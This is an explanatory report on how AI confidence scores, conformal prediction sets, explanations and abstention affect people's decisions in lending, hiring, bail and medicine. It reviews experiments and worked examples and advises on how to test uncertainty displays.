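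Miscalibration is also hard to notice. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people using an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The group's rate of misuse, meaning reliance on wrong advice, was 41%, compared with 28% in the comparison group.

### When the outcome comes late or never

Most people who use AI to assess others don't get feedback like this. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, and a bail judge may never hear about a new arrest.

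Slow feedback is a serious problem because it takes many cases to notice a moderate error in confidence scores. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to 20 predictions, but such predictions are right only 80% of the time. We would expect four mistakes instead of two. But a calibrated system would make four or more mistakes in about 13% of such batches, so a careful user couldn't conclude much from one batch. A loan officer might need years to collect enough outcomes, and by then the lender may have replaced the system.

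Missing outcomes are worse, because they hide errors in one direction only. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10%. If the software estimates a 5% risk for people whose real risk is 15%, the lender approves them and can discover the error when more of them default than predicted. If it estimates a 15% risk for people whose real risk is 5%, the lender rejects them and never finds out that the estimate was too high.

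The same is true of rejected job applicants and detained defendants. In the dot experiment, people with the underconfident AI built up trust mainly when it turned out to be right despite a low score. The equivalent in hiring is a poorly rated applicant who succeeds, and a recruiter who follows the system never sees one.

### Following confident advice without deciding better

Even someone who knows how far to trust a confidence score may gain nothing from it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment that shows why.

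Seventy-two participants, recruited online, predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how often people who shared each fact earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, first alone and then with the option of using the AI's answer. Half of them saw a confidence score, which gave the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

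Seeing the confidence score affected when people followed the AI. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who could see the score adopted its answer more often than those who couldn't. Below 80%, the two groups differed little. Without the score, people followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level.

Yet the final decisions were no more accurate. The study was small and could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but Zhang and colleagues give a good reason why there was little to gain. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Relying on their own judgment didn't help when the AI was unsure, and they usually agreed with it already when it was confident.

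The next table shows how much this overlap can matter. It describes an AI and two people who each judge 200 cases. Both people get 125 right on their own, but one struggles with the same cases as the AI and the other with different ones.

| Correct answers | AI | Person who finds the same cases hard | Person who finds different cases hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases where the AI is confident | 90 | 75 | 60 |
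| 100 cases where the AI is unsure | 55 | 50 | 65 |
| All 200, following the AI only when it is confident | – | 140 | 155 |

Always following the AI would give 145 correct answers. If both people use the confidence score in the obvious way, the first gets 140 right and the second gets 155, although they are equally good at the task.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants knowledge the AI lacked by hiding marital status from the AI. This had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, perhaps because the AI's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%. Real experts can know much more that an AI doesn't, and the physicians who checked X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome were rarely unsure about the same images as the AI. In later online experiments, Marusich and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates improved decisions, so the result for incomes doesn't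 always hold.

### Calibration for someone who already has an opinion

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that a perfectly calibrated score can still mislead a sensible person. Such a score is right on average across all cases, but it may be wrong for the cases about which the person using it holds a particular opinion.

Suppose an AI reads CVs and estimates each applicant's chance of doing well in a job. A recruiter then interviews the applicants and wants to hire anyone with a better than even chance.

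| AI's estimate | Recruiter's opinion | Applicants | Number who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 28 (56%) |
| 60% | Favourable | 50 | 32 (64%) |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 80% | Favourable | 80 | 72 (90%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the first 100 applicants and 80 of the other 100 would do well. The recruiter's opinion is also informative. But among the applicants the recruiter doubts, those with the higher score are less likely to do well. This could happen if the recruiter doubts people with ordinary CVs mostly because of their CVs, which the AI has already taken into account, but doubts people with impressive CVs only when the interview goes badly.

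The best policy is to reject only the 20 doubtful applicants with a score of 80%. No recruiter would reject them while hiring doubtful applicants with a score of 60%, because holding a higher score against someone seems absurd. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned with the user's own confidence if the real chance never falls when the AI's confidence and the user's both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same.

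Their remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's confidence. The recruiter would give an opinion first, and the AI would then show 56%, 64%, 40% or 90%. Anyone could use those numbers correctly by hiring when the number is above 50%. This would also deal with the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, because the number would already include the user's opinion.

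They reanalysed 15,063 judgments from an earlier study and found that the AI's confidence was best aligned with people's own in a task about recognising cities. This was also the only one of the four tasks in which people with the AI did better than the AI alone. Alignment was worst in a task about predicting incomes from census data, much like the one Zhang and colleagues used. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so alignment may not explain the difference in performance.

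### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment that varied alignment directly. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

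The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the misaligned group, the sample tended to have too few red cards when the pile had more of them than the AI's number implied, and too many when the pile had fewer. In two better-aligned groups, the sample was either fair or exaggerated in the right direction.

When their first guess was the worse bet, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. They kept a first guess that was already the better bet 1 or 2 points less often.

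I doubt the 15 points measure the value of alignment alone, because the groups saw different cards. In the misaligned group, the misleading samples also resembled the AI's number, so the AI had fewer chances to contradict a bad guess. The theory doesn't predict such a large gap either. The researchers calculated the best accuracy someone could reach while always trusting higher scores more, and it was nearly the same in every group.

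A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison with the misaligned group because it saw the same kind of misleading samples. For this group, the researchers had used data from 302 other people to recalibrate the AI's numbers for each of four levels of the participant's own confidence. The largest alignment error fell from 20 points to 12. Participants made the better final guess about 2 points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, though the evidence was strong only for good first guesses. This is a small benefit for a method that requires every user to state their confidence before seeing the AI's, but better recalibration might increase it.

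Alignment might also make a score easier to learn. In the card game, a person with four levels of their own confidence and 13 possible AI scores has 52 combinations to learn about. If the scores are aligned, the person needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez proved in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) that the losses from learning grow more slowly when scores are aligned. They then ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the census incomes, where alignment was poor.

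These were algorithms, and people may learn differently. The proof also assumes that the user sees every outcome. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave cases where that isn't true, such as lending, to future work.

Users can also change after a developer has fitted the scores to them. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's confidence. Some became more confident than their accuracy justified, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions. A developer who calibrates a score to what recruiters say before they have used the system may therefore have to recalibrate it once they are used to the system.

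## Lists of possible answers instead of one answer

A doctor who sees a 60% confidence score on a diagnosis knows that the system may be wrong, but not what else the patient might have. A prediction set lists every plausible answer. Developers usually build these sets with a method called conformal prediction.

### Building a list

Suppose a system looks at photographs of rashes and gives a probability to each of four causes: eczema, psoriasis, ringworm, and skin lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. A hospital wants lists that contain the true cause for 90% of patients.

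1. Take past patients whose true diagnosis the hospital knows and whose photographs the developers did not use to train the system. Here there are nine.
2. Score each patient by subtracting from 1 the probability that the system gave to the true cause. If it gave the true cause 95%, the score is 0.05. High scores mean bad misses.
3. Find the cutoff. The nine scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, and the cutoff is the highest, 0.80.
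4. For a new patient, score all four causes in the same way and list those that score 0.80 or less. These are the causes with a probability of at least 20%.

| New patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Skin lymphoma | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 4% | 3% | 1% | Eczema |
| Second | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | Eczema, psoriasis |
| Third | 35% | 28% | 22% | 15% | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |

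With nine past patients, the cutoff is their highest score. If all ten patients, including the new one, come from the same population, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new patient's true cause has a one-in-ten chance of scoring above the cutoff and being left off the list. With *n* past patients, the cutoff is the score in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up and counting from the lowest. For 1,000 past patients, that is the 901st score.

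This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor system produces longer lists.

### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over both new patients and the different sets of past patients a hospital might use to set its cutoff. With only nine past patients, about one hospital in seven would set a cutoff that puts the true cause on the list less than 80% of the time. With 1,000, the true rate would almost always be between 87% and 93%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore finds the method valuable in medicine when there are enough past cases.

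The 90% is an average over all patients and does not apply to a particular one. If 80% of patients have light skin and 20% have dark skin, the lists could contain the true cause for 95% of the first group and only 70% of the second, and still average 90%. A system could even meet the guarantee by listing every possible cause for nine patients in ten and no causes for the tenth.

Specialists also make this mistake. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that if a patient's list at the 95% level contains diseases B and D, this patient has B or D "with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues compare this mistake to a common misreading of confidence intervals, and note that some applied papers call the lists "personalized".

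The guarantee also no longer holds if the population changes. If ringworm spreads through local schools and the system is bad at recognising it, lists made with the old cutoff will leave out the true cause more than 10% of the time.

Lists that are usually right can still miss a rare condition. The clinicians interviewed for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) described scanning stroke patients to rule out bleeding before giving a drug that dissolves clots. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, lists that never mention bleeding could still be right 90% of the time. A hospital can fix this by using data from past patients who had bleeds to set a separate cutoff for bleeds. It needs at least 99 such patients to guarantee that lists will include 99% of bleeds.

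A list also doesn't show how likely each answer is. The second patient's list omits skin lymphoma, although a 5% chance of cancer may well justify a biopsy. A doctor who saw calibrated probabilities could decide whether to do one.

### Lists for yes-or-no outcomes

A list is least informative when there are only two possible answers. With the same cutoff of 0.80, a defendant with a risk below 20% gets the list "no new offence", one above 80% gets "new offence", and everyone in between gets both. Defendants at 22% and 78% therefore get identical lists, although a judge whose threshold for detention is a 45% risk should release the first and detain the second.

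A third answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a comment on a blog post by Jessica Hullman, a reader compares two people on probation. One has a 10% chance of committing a violent offence and an 80% chance of committing a non-violent one, while the other has chances of 20% and 5%. If a violent offence is five times as harmful as a non-violent one, the first person has the higher expected harm, but if it is ten times as harmful, the second does. With our cutoff, the first person's list would be "non-violent offence" and the second's would be "violent offence" and "no offence". A probation officer couldn't calculate expected harm from those lists.

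A list that includes both possible answers can still work as an abstention. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* predicts how lung cancer patients will respond to treatment, and recommends closer monitoring or more tests for patients whose list includes both answers. But such a list, like a confidence score near 50%, doesn't show whether more tests would help.

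Lists are more useful when there are many possible answers and the differences between them suggest what to do next. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer patient whose list contained three subtypes: one with low levels of a protein called HER2, one without it, and "indeterminate". The doctor can see that the HER2 level is still uncertain and order a test for it.

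### Do lists improve decisions?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. For each of three tasks, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list whose length varied. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants saw the stated rate but not which answer the model ranked highest.

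| Task | Average length of varying lists | Gain over no list | Gain over fixed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object photographed from an odd angle | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Identify the emotion in a Reddit comment | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence, such as "athlete" or "company" | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of participants' accuracy, and all six are statistically significant. For the Reddit comments, accuracy rose from 55.4% with fixed lists to 59.1%.

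It is hard to say how much of this came from knowing when the model was uncertain, because the varying lists were also shorter and helped most when they contained a single answer. A single-answer list shows participants the model's top answer, which they can't identify in a fixed list of three. That top answer was right for 67% of the Reddit comments, so participants would have done better by always copying it, if they had known which it was.

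Participants with varying lists chose an answer outside the list 5%, 8% and 1% of the time in the three tasks. Based on the stated rates, the lists would be wrong 6%, 8% and 2% of the time, so people overrode them about as often as they should have, though not necessarily when the lists were wrong.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared lists of possible answers with a single answer shown with a confidence score. Their 599 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the images had distortions such as blur or artificial snow. Overall accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal lists. The differences between the three AI displays were small overall but larger for particular kinds of image.

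| Images | Average list length | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter lists | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, longer lists | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

An image was "easy" if the model gave the correct label a high probability. The model's top answer was right for every easy image in the experiment, so adding alternatives could only distract people. For hard images the top answer was usually wrong, and a list gave people a chance to find the correct label. A designer can't show lists only for hard images, though, because the researchers needed the correct labels to know which images were hard.

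Participants also did worse with longer lists. On hard ordinary images, their accuracy with conformal lists was 74% when the lists averaged 8 labels and 53% when they averaged 51, although these were different images and the second group may have been harder for people. When participants with conformal lists mislabelled an ordinary image, the correct label was on the list 60% of the time. In the last row of the table, lists of about 91 labels did not improve on the 52% accuracy of people without any AI.

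The experiment didn't test what happens when the guarantee fails. The lists grew longer for the distorted images, so they still contained the correct label about 95% of the time. Hullman, one of the researchers, writes that the team would ideally have included cases where the stated rate was false.

### Why some groups gain more than others

In the 2024 trial, lists sometimes made people less accurate on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets. If the same happened with groups of people, lists could make a doctor's diagnoses more accurate for some patients and less accurate for others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this with 600 new participants in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025).

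All three tasks involved classifying people. Participants identified someone's occupation from a photograph, someone's occupation from a short biography, or the emotion in an actor's voice. Some participants worked alone, while others saw lists built with one cutoff for everyone, with a separate cutoff for each age group or gender, or with a different method. Researchers have often recommended separate cutoffs for fairness, because the lists then contain the right answer equally often for every group.

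The table shows the odds of a correct answer for participants with lists, relative to those without. A value of 1.34 is equivalent to raising someone's accuracy from 50% to 57%, and a value below 1 means the lists lowered accuracy.

| Task | Person classified | One cutoff | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | Under 25 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| | 25 to 65 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| | Over 65 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
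| | Age unclear | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Occupation from biography | Woman | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| | Man | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Emotion from voice | Woman | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| | Man | 1.36 | 1.12 |

With one cutoff, the gains were uneven in the two occupation tasks and almost equal in the voice task. The unevenness in the photograph task probably starts with the model's accuracy, which was 22 percentage points higher for young people than for the worst age group. A model that has high confidence more often produces more short lists, and short lists help people most.

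Separate cutoffs widened the gap in all three tasks. To include the right occupation more often for a group that is hard for the model to classify, the system has to add more occupations to that group's lists, while it can remove some from the lists for an easier group. In the photograph task, separate cutoffs reduced the largest difference between age groups in how often lists contained the right answer from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but increased the largest difference in average list length from 0.75 occupations to 3.16. A participant looking at a photograph of an older person was then more likely to have the right answer on the list, but had to pick it out from more wrong ones.

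The apparent harm to older people is uncertain. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed someone who looked over 65, so the 0.91 is based on roughly 160 answers and is not statistically significant. The evidence that separate cutoffs widen the gap is stronger because it comes from all three tasks.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend making average list lengths equal across groups instead. In their experiments, groups with similar list lengths gained similar amounts, while differences in how often the lists contained the right answer were not clearly related to the gains. However, shortening the lists for a difficult group would leave out the right answer more often. Telling users that the lists contain the right answer 90% of the time for everyone would then mislead them about that group. Improving the model for the difficult group would avoid this trade-off.

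Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, repeated the three tasks with language models instead of people. Separate cutoffs again widened the gap in every task, but by very different amounts. In the voice task, the advantage of the group that gained more rose from 1% to 28% among humans and from 11% to 79% among language models. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the 2025 trials, then tested other methods and added a task about predicting people's income. One promising method, which has not yet been tested with humans, sets separate cutoffs for clusters of similar answers rather than for groups of people.

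### Lists for professionals

None of these trials tested people who assess others for a living. Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions but found it hard to get access to physicians. No published trial seems to have measured whether doctors, judges or recruiters make better decisions with conformal lists.

Professionals may also object to what the lists contain. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists for images of cervical cells with several experts' answers. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes.

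The closest experiment with professionals tested ordinary lists from a language model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly varied the format of the advice given to radiologists and collected 2,020 assessments. According to a trade-press summary, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Doctors routinely use such lists, so unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain the result.

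## Choosing and testing a way to state uncertainty

Anyone who builds or buys an AI that assesses people has to choose what kind of uncertainty to show, in what form, and when in the decision to show it. None of the formats described so far works best everywhere, so a reasonable first question is whether showing uncertainty helps at all.

### Does showing confidence help on average?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. To average results from very different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

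| AI's confidence | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 101 | +0.59 | −0.12 |
| Not shown | 269 | +0.66 | −0.29 |

Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on either measure, and the two small differences were in opposite directions. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that researchers give the subject less attention.

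The evidence does not fully support that advice. The comparison is between experiments that differ in many other ways, and it groups accurate confidence scores with misleading ones. If accurate scores help people and misleading ones hurt them, we would expect an average effect near zero.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (by 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (by 0.54). One team ran the same experiment on three tasks, two of which show this contrast. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

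A later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents found and coded the studies, and the October 2026 version pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone (by 0.35). The paper gives no result for displayed confidence.

The typical experiment may also test confidence scores under poor conditions, because people aren't told the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with this feedback. People and AI together did somewhat better in those conditions (+0.12 compared with the better of the two alone, against −0.17 without feedback). This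 evidence is tentative, because none of the studies randomly varied the feedback. But it fits the experiment with coloured dots, in which people needed feedback to learn how much to trust a score.

### What is uncertain, and who can do something about it

"Confidence: 60%" leaves the reader to guess what the doubt is about. Each kind of doubt about a defendant calls for a different sentence:

- "About 40 of 100 people with this record are arrested again" describes the risk.
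- "This estimate is based on 12 similar people" describes doubt about the risk.
- "The file has no information about housing" describes something the system doesn't know.

The last sentence is the most useful to someone who can ask the defendant a question. It also makes clear that information is missing from the file. This matters because people may read a model's uncertainty as a flaw in the candidate, as a member of the recruitment focus group warned. Nobody seems to have tested whether such wording prevents this mistake.

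A range is little use to someone who must decide on the spot, which may be why seeing one made no difference to the court professionals. An institution could therefore show the range only where the decision-maker can order a test, request a document or refer the case.

An institution could also have the software work out whether a further check is worthwhile and display "a home visit could change this recommendation" instead of a range. The institution would then have to choose openly the decision threshold it now sets implicitly. But a judge or doctor with a different threshold would get the wrong prompt, so the probability should stay visible.

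### Numbers, words and explanations

Words are easy to read but vague. Jurors who saw the label "high risk" rated a man's risk much higher than jurors who saw the rate it stood for. Poelitz and colleagues summarise research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. Small changes in wording can also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

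Numbers avoid the vagueness, but they don't reliably improve decisions either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from a law school entrance exam. An AI suggested an answer to every question and was right on six. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw an explanation or the probability it assigned to each option.

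| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations clearly worked best in this experiment. But in a similar experiment with visual puzzles, neither explanations nor probabilities worked significantly better than showing the AI's answer alone. Both experiments had only 20 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

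Explanations seem less helpful when the AI is assessing a person. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. When a language model explained its prediction, they followed the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change. Some of the same researchers earlier found that uncertainty estimates improved decisions in experiments that drew on the same cases.

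The tasks may differ in that a reader can check a logical argument step by step. An argument that a student will fail because they study little and miss classes can be sound at every step and still reach the wrong conclusion, because many such students pass. An employer that buys a system with fluent explanations should therefore be careful about treating those explanations as a substitute for a probability.

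### Where in a long answer the doubt appears

A language model that assesses a job application or a medical record may write several paragraphs in which some claims are much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of marking uncertainty in a model's answer, though not in assessments of people. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight medical questions, such as whether a stated fact about a disease was true. Each question came with a language model's answer, and half of these answers were correct. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

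One group saw no uncertainty estimate. Another saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The last group saw the answer with individual words shaded red, darker where the model was less sure of the word.

| Where the uncertainty appeared | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
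|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 384 answers in each, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, whereas a warning should lower it. When only a few words are red, readers may think someone has checked the rest. The shading is also a poor guide to facts. A word can be shaded because the model gives similar probabilities to "doctor" and "physician", even though the choice doesn't change the claim, and a false sentence can have no shaded words at all.

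The diagram made people check less, though it did not make them agree more. They clicked on a link for about 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty estimates. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking. This is worrying because an uncertainty estimate is most valuable when it leads someone to look for more information.

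The experiment can't show that the position of the mark caused these effects, because the versions also looked very different from one another and their scores came from different sources. The word scores came from the model's internal probabilities, while the others came from asking the model how sure it was. The researchers deliberately left the scores as unreliable as those of current systems tend to be, so more reliable scores might have helped.

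For assessments of people, marking each claim still seems the most promising option, since a recruiter can verify "managed a team of 12" but can't verify a whole evaluation at once. A developer who tries it should measure how often people open the source document, because the marks could easily lead them to check less.

### When to abstain, and in what words

Most systems that abstain do so when their confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of how well a person would do on the same case. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI learned both to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. The AI classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and left the rest to people. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

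Cohen and colleagues used recorded answers to their visual puzzles to test a simpler way of dividing decisions between participants and the AI. They replaced the participant's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's most likely answer was much more probable than its second. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Those participants had seen the same probabilities, so a simple rule made better use of them than people did. But a rule fitted to one set of puzzles may do worse on new ones.

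Pooled evidence gives some support for dividing a task between people and the AI, but the evidence is limited. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that gave each a separate part of the task did better than other combinations. The 2024 analysis found only four results for combinations of this kind, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

The message that replaces a withheld answer needs as much care as the rule for withholding it. The clinicians who read "the model defers to you" missed more treatments than they had without AI. Two changes seem worth testing. The message could give the reason, for example "no score for pneumonia, because the X-ray is blurred". If the reason is that the score was close to the threshold, the message should say so, since that is useful evidence about the patient. The display could also hide its scores for other conditions until the doctor has assessed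 the one it left out.

### Whether people should answer first

A common proposal for preventing automation bias is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) suggests hiding the AI's output until an accountant has entered a conclusion, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper calls it an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people stick with a wrong first answer.

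*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. With these designs, people followed wrong recommendations less often than they did with ordinary explanations. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, people tended to like a design less the better they did with it.

On the other hand, people who have committed to an answer often keep it when they shouldn't. Across the ten datasets analysed in Berger and colleagues' *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with a correct AI changed their minds only 34% of the time. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%.

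*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, found no clear overall advantage to using an AI as a first opinion rather than a second. Clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases with the AI as a first opinion and 82% with it as a second, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with ordinary resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that encouraged clinicians to follow it would probably have helped them. The result might reverse with a weaker AI.

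Answering independently doesn't stop people from being influenced afterwards, either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' own estimates with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's. On average they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two estimates is the best guess when they are equally good and their errors are unrelated. Moving further under time pressure is harder to defend, since having less time doesn't make the AI more accurate.

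#### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose that one person answer without ever seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this method by combining answers that people had already given without AI. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, one of which concerned rearrest, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

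The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers that were in dispute, compared with 80% for people who received the AI's advice and could stick to their own view. But the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, compared with 34% for those who received its advice.

At these rates, the second person would be right in about 21 of the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases. Always siding with the AI would also give 21, while people who got advice would be right in 17 or 18. On average, the second person adds about as much accuracy as always following the AI. But in the datasets where people with advice were already more accurate than the AI, the procedure was more accurate still.

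A court or hospital may still prefer this method, because a human approves every decision. It requires people who can do the task unaided, and a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time. A real second reviewer who knows there is a dispute may also behave differently from people who were simply answering a question.

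Whatever the procedure in daily use, a trial should record first answers, since nobody can measure reliance properly without them.

### Comparing two displays

Suppose an employer tests two ways of showing uncertainty, A and B, using the same AI's answers to the same 400 cases. The AI is right on 300 of them. Each answer is yes or no, so overriding a wrong answer makes the final decision right.

| | Display A | Display B |
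|---|---|---|
| Overrides when the AI was right | 30 of 300 (10%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| Overrides when the AI was wrong | 30 of 100 (30%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 55% |
| Right final decisions | 270 + 30 = 300 (75%) | 225 + 45 = 270 (67.5%) |

B makes decisions worse, because it prevents 15 errors but causes 45 new ones. An employer that measures only how often people follow wrong advice would mistake B for a clear improvement.

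The override rates show why. With either display, people were 20 percentage points more likely to override a wrong answer than a right one. B led them to override more answers of both kinds, but they were no better at telling which were wrong. Only 15 of the 60 extra overrides (25%) were of wrong answers, the same as the AI's overall error rate.

A isn't a success either, because its 75% accuracy is what the employer would get by following the AI every time. In a yes-or-no task, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Exactly half were right with A, and only 37.5% with B.

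Cohen and colleagues' results on logic questions show the same pattern in real data, although chance could explain it. When probabilities were added, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people corrected rose by 7.5 percentage points, and their agreement with its right answers fell by the same amount. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, their accuracy fell slightly.

B could still be the better choice if some errors matter more than others. For example, if all 15 errors it prevents are missed cancers and all 45 it causes are needless scans, B is better when a missed cancer is more than three times as bad as a needless scan. The employer or hospital should therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately, and decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

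### Running the test

Test participants should be the people who will use the system. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. The changes those studies tested, such as adding explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. A buyer can't assume that a display will help just because a similar one helped elsewhere.

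The best test material is past cases with known outcomes, in the same mix that users will see at work. If the test contains far more AI errors than real life does, a display that makes people suspicious of the AI will look better than it is. Participants should be randomly assigned to different displays, with one group working without the AI. They should also be able to take the same actions as in their jobs, such as requesting a document.

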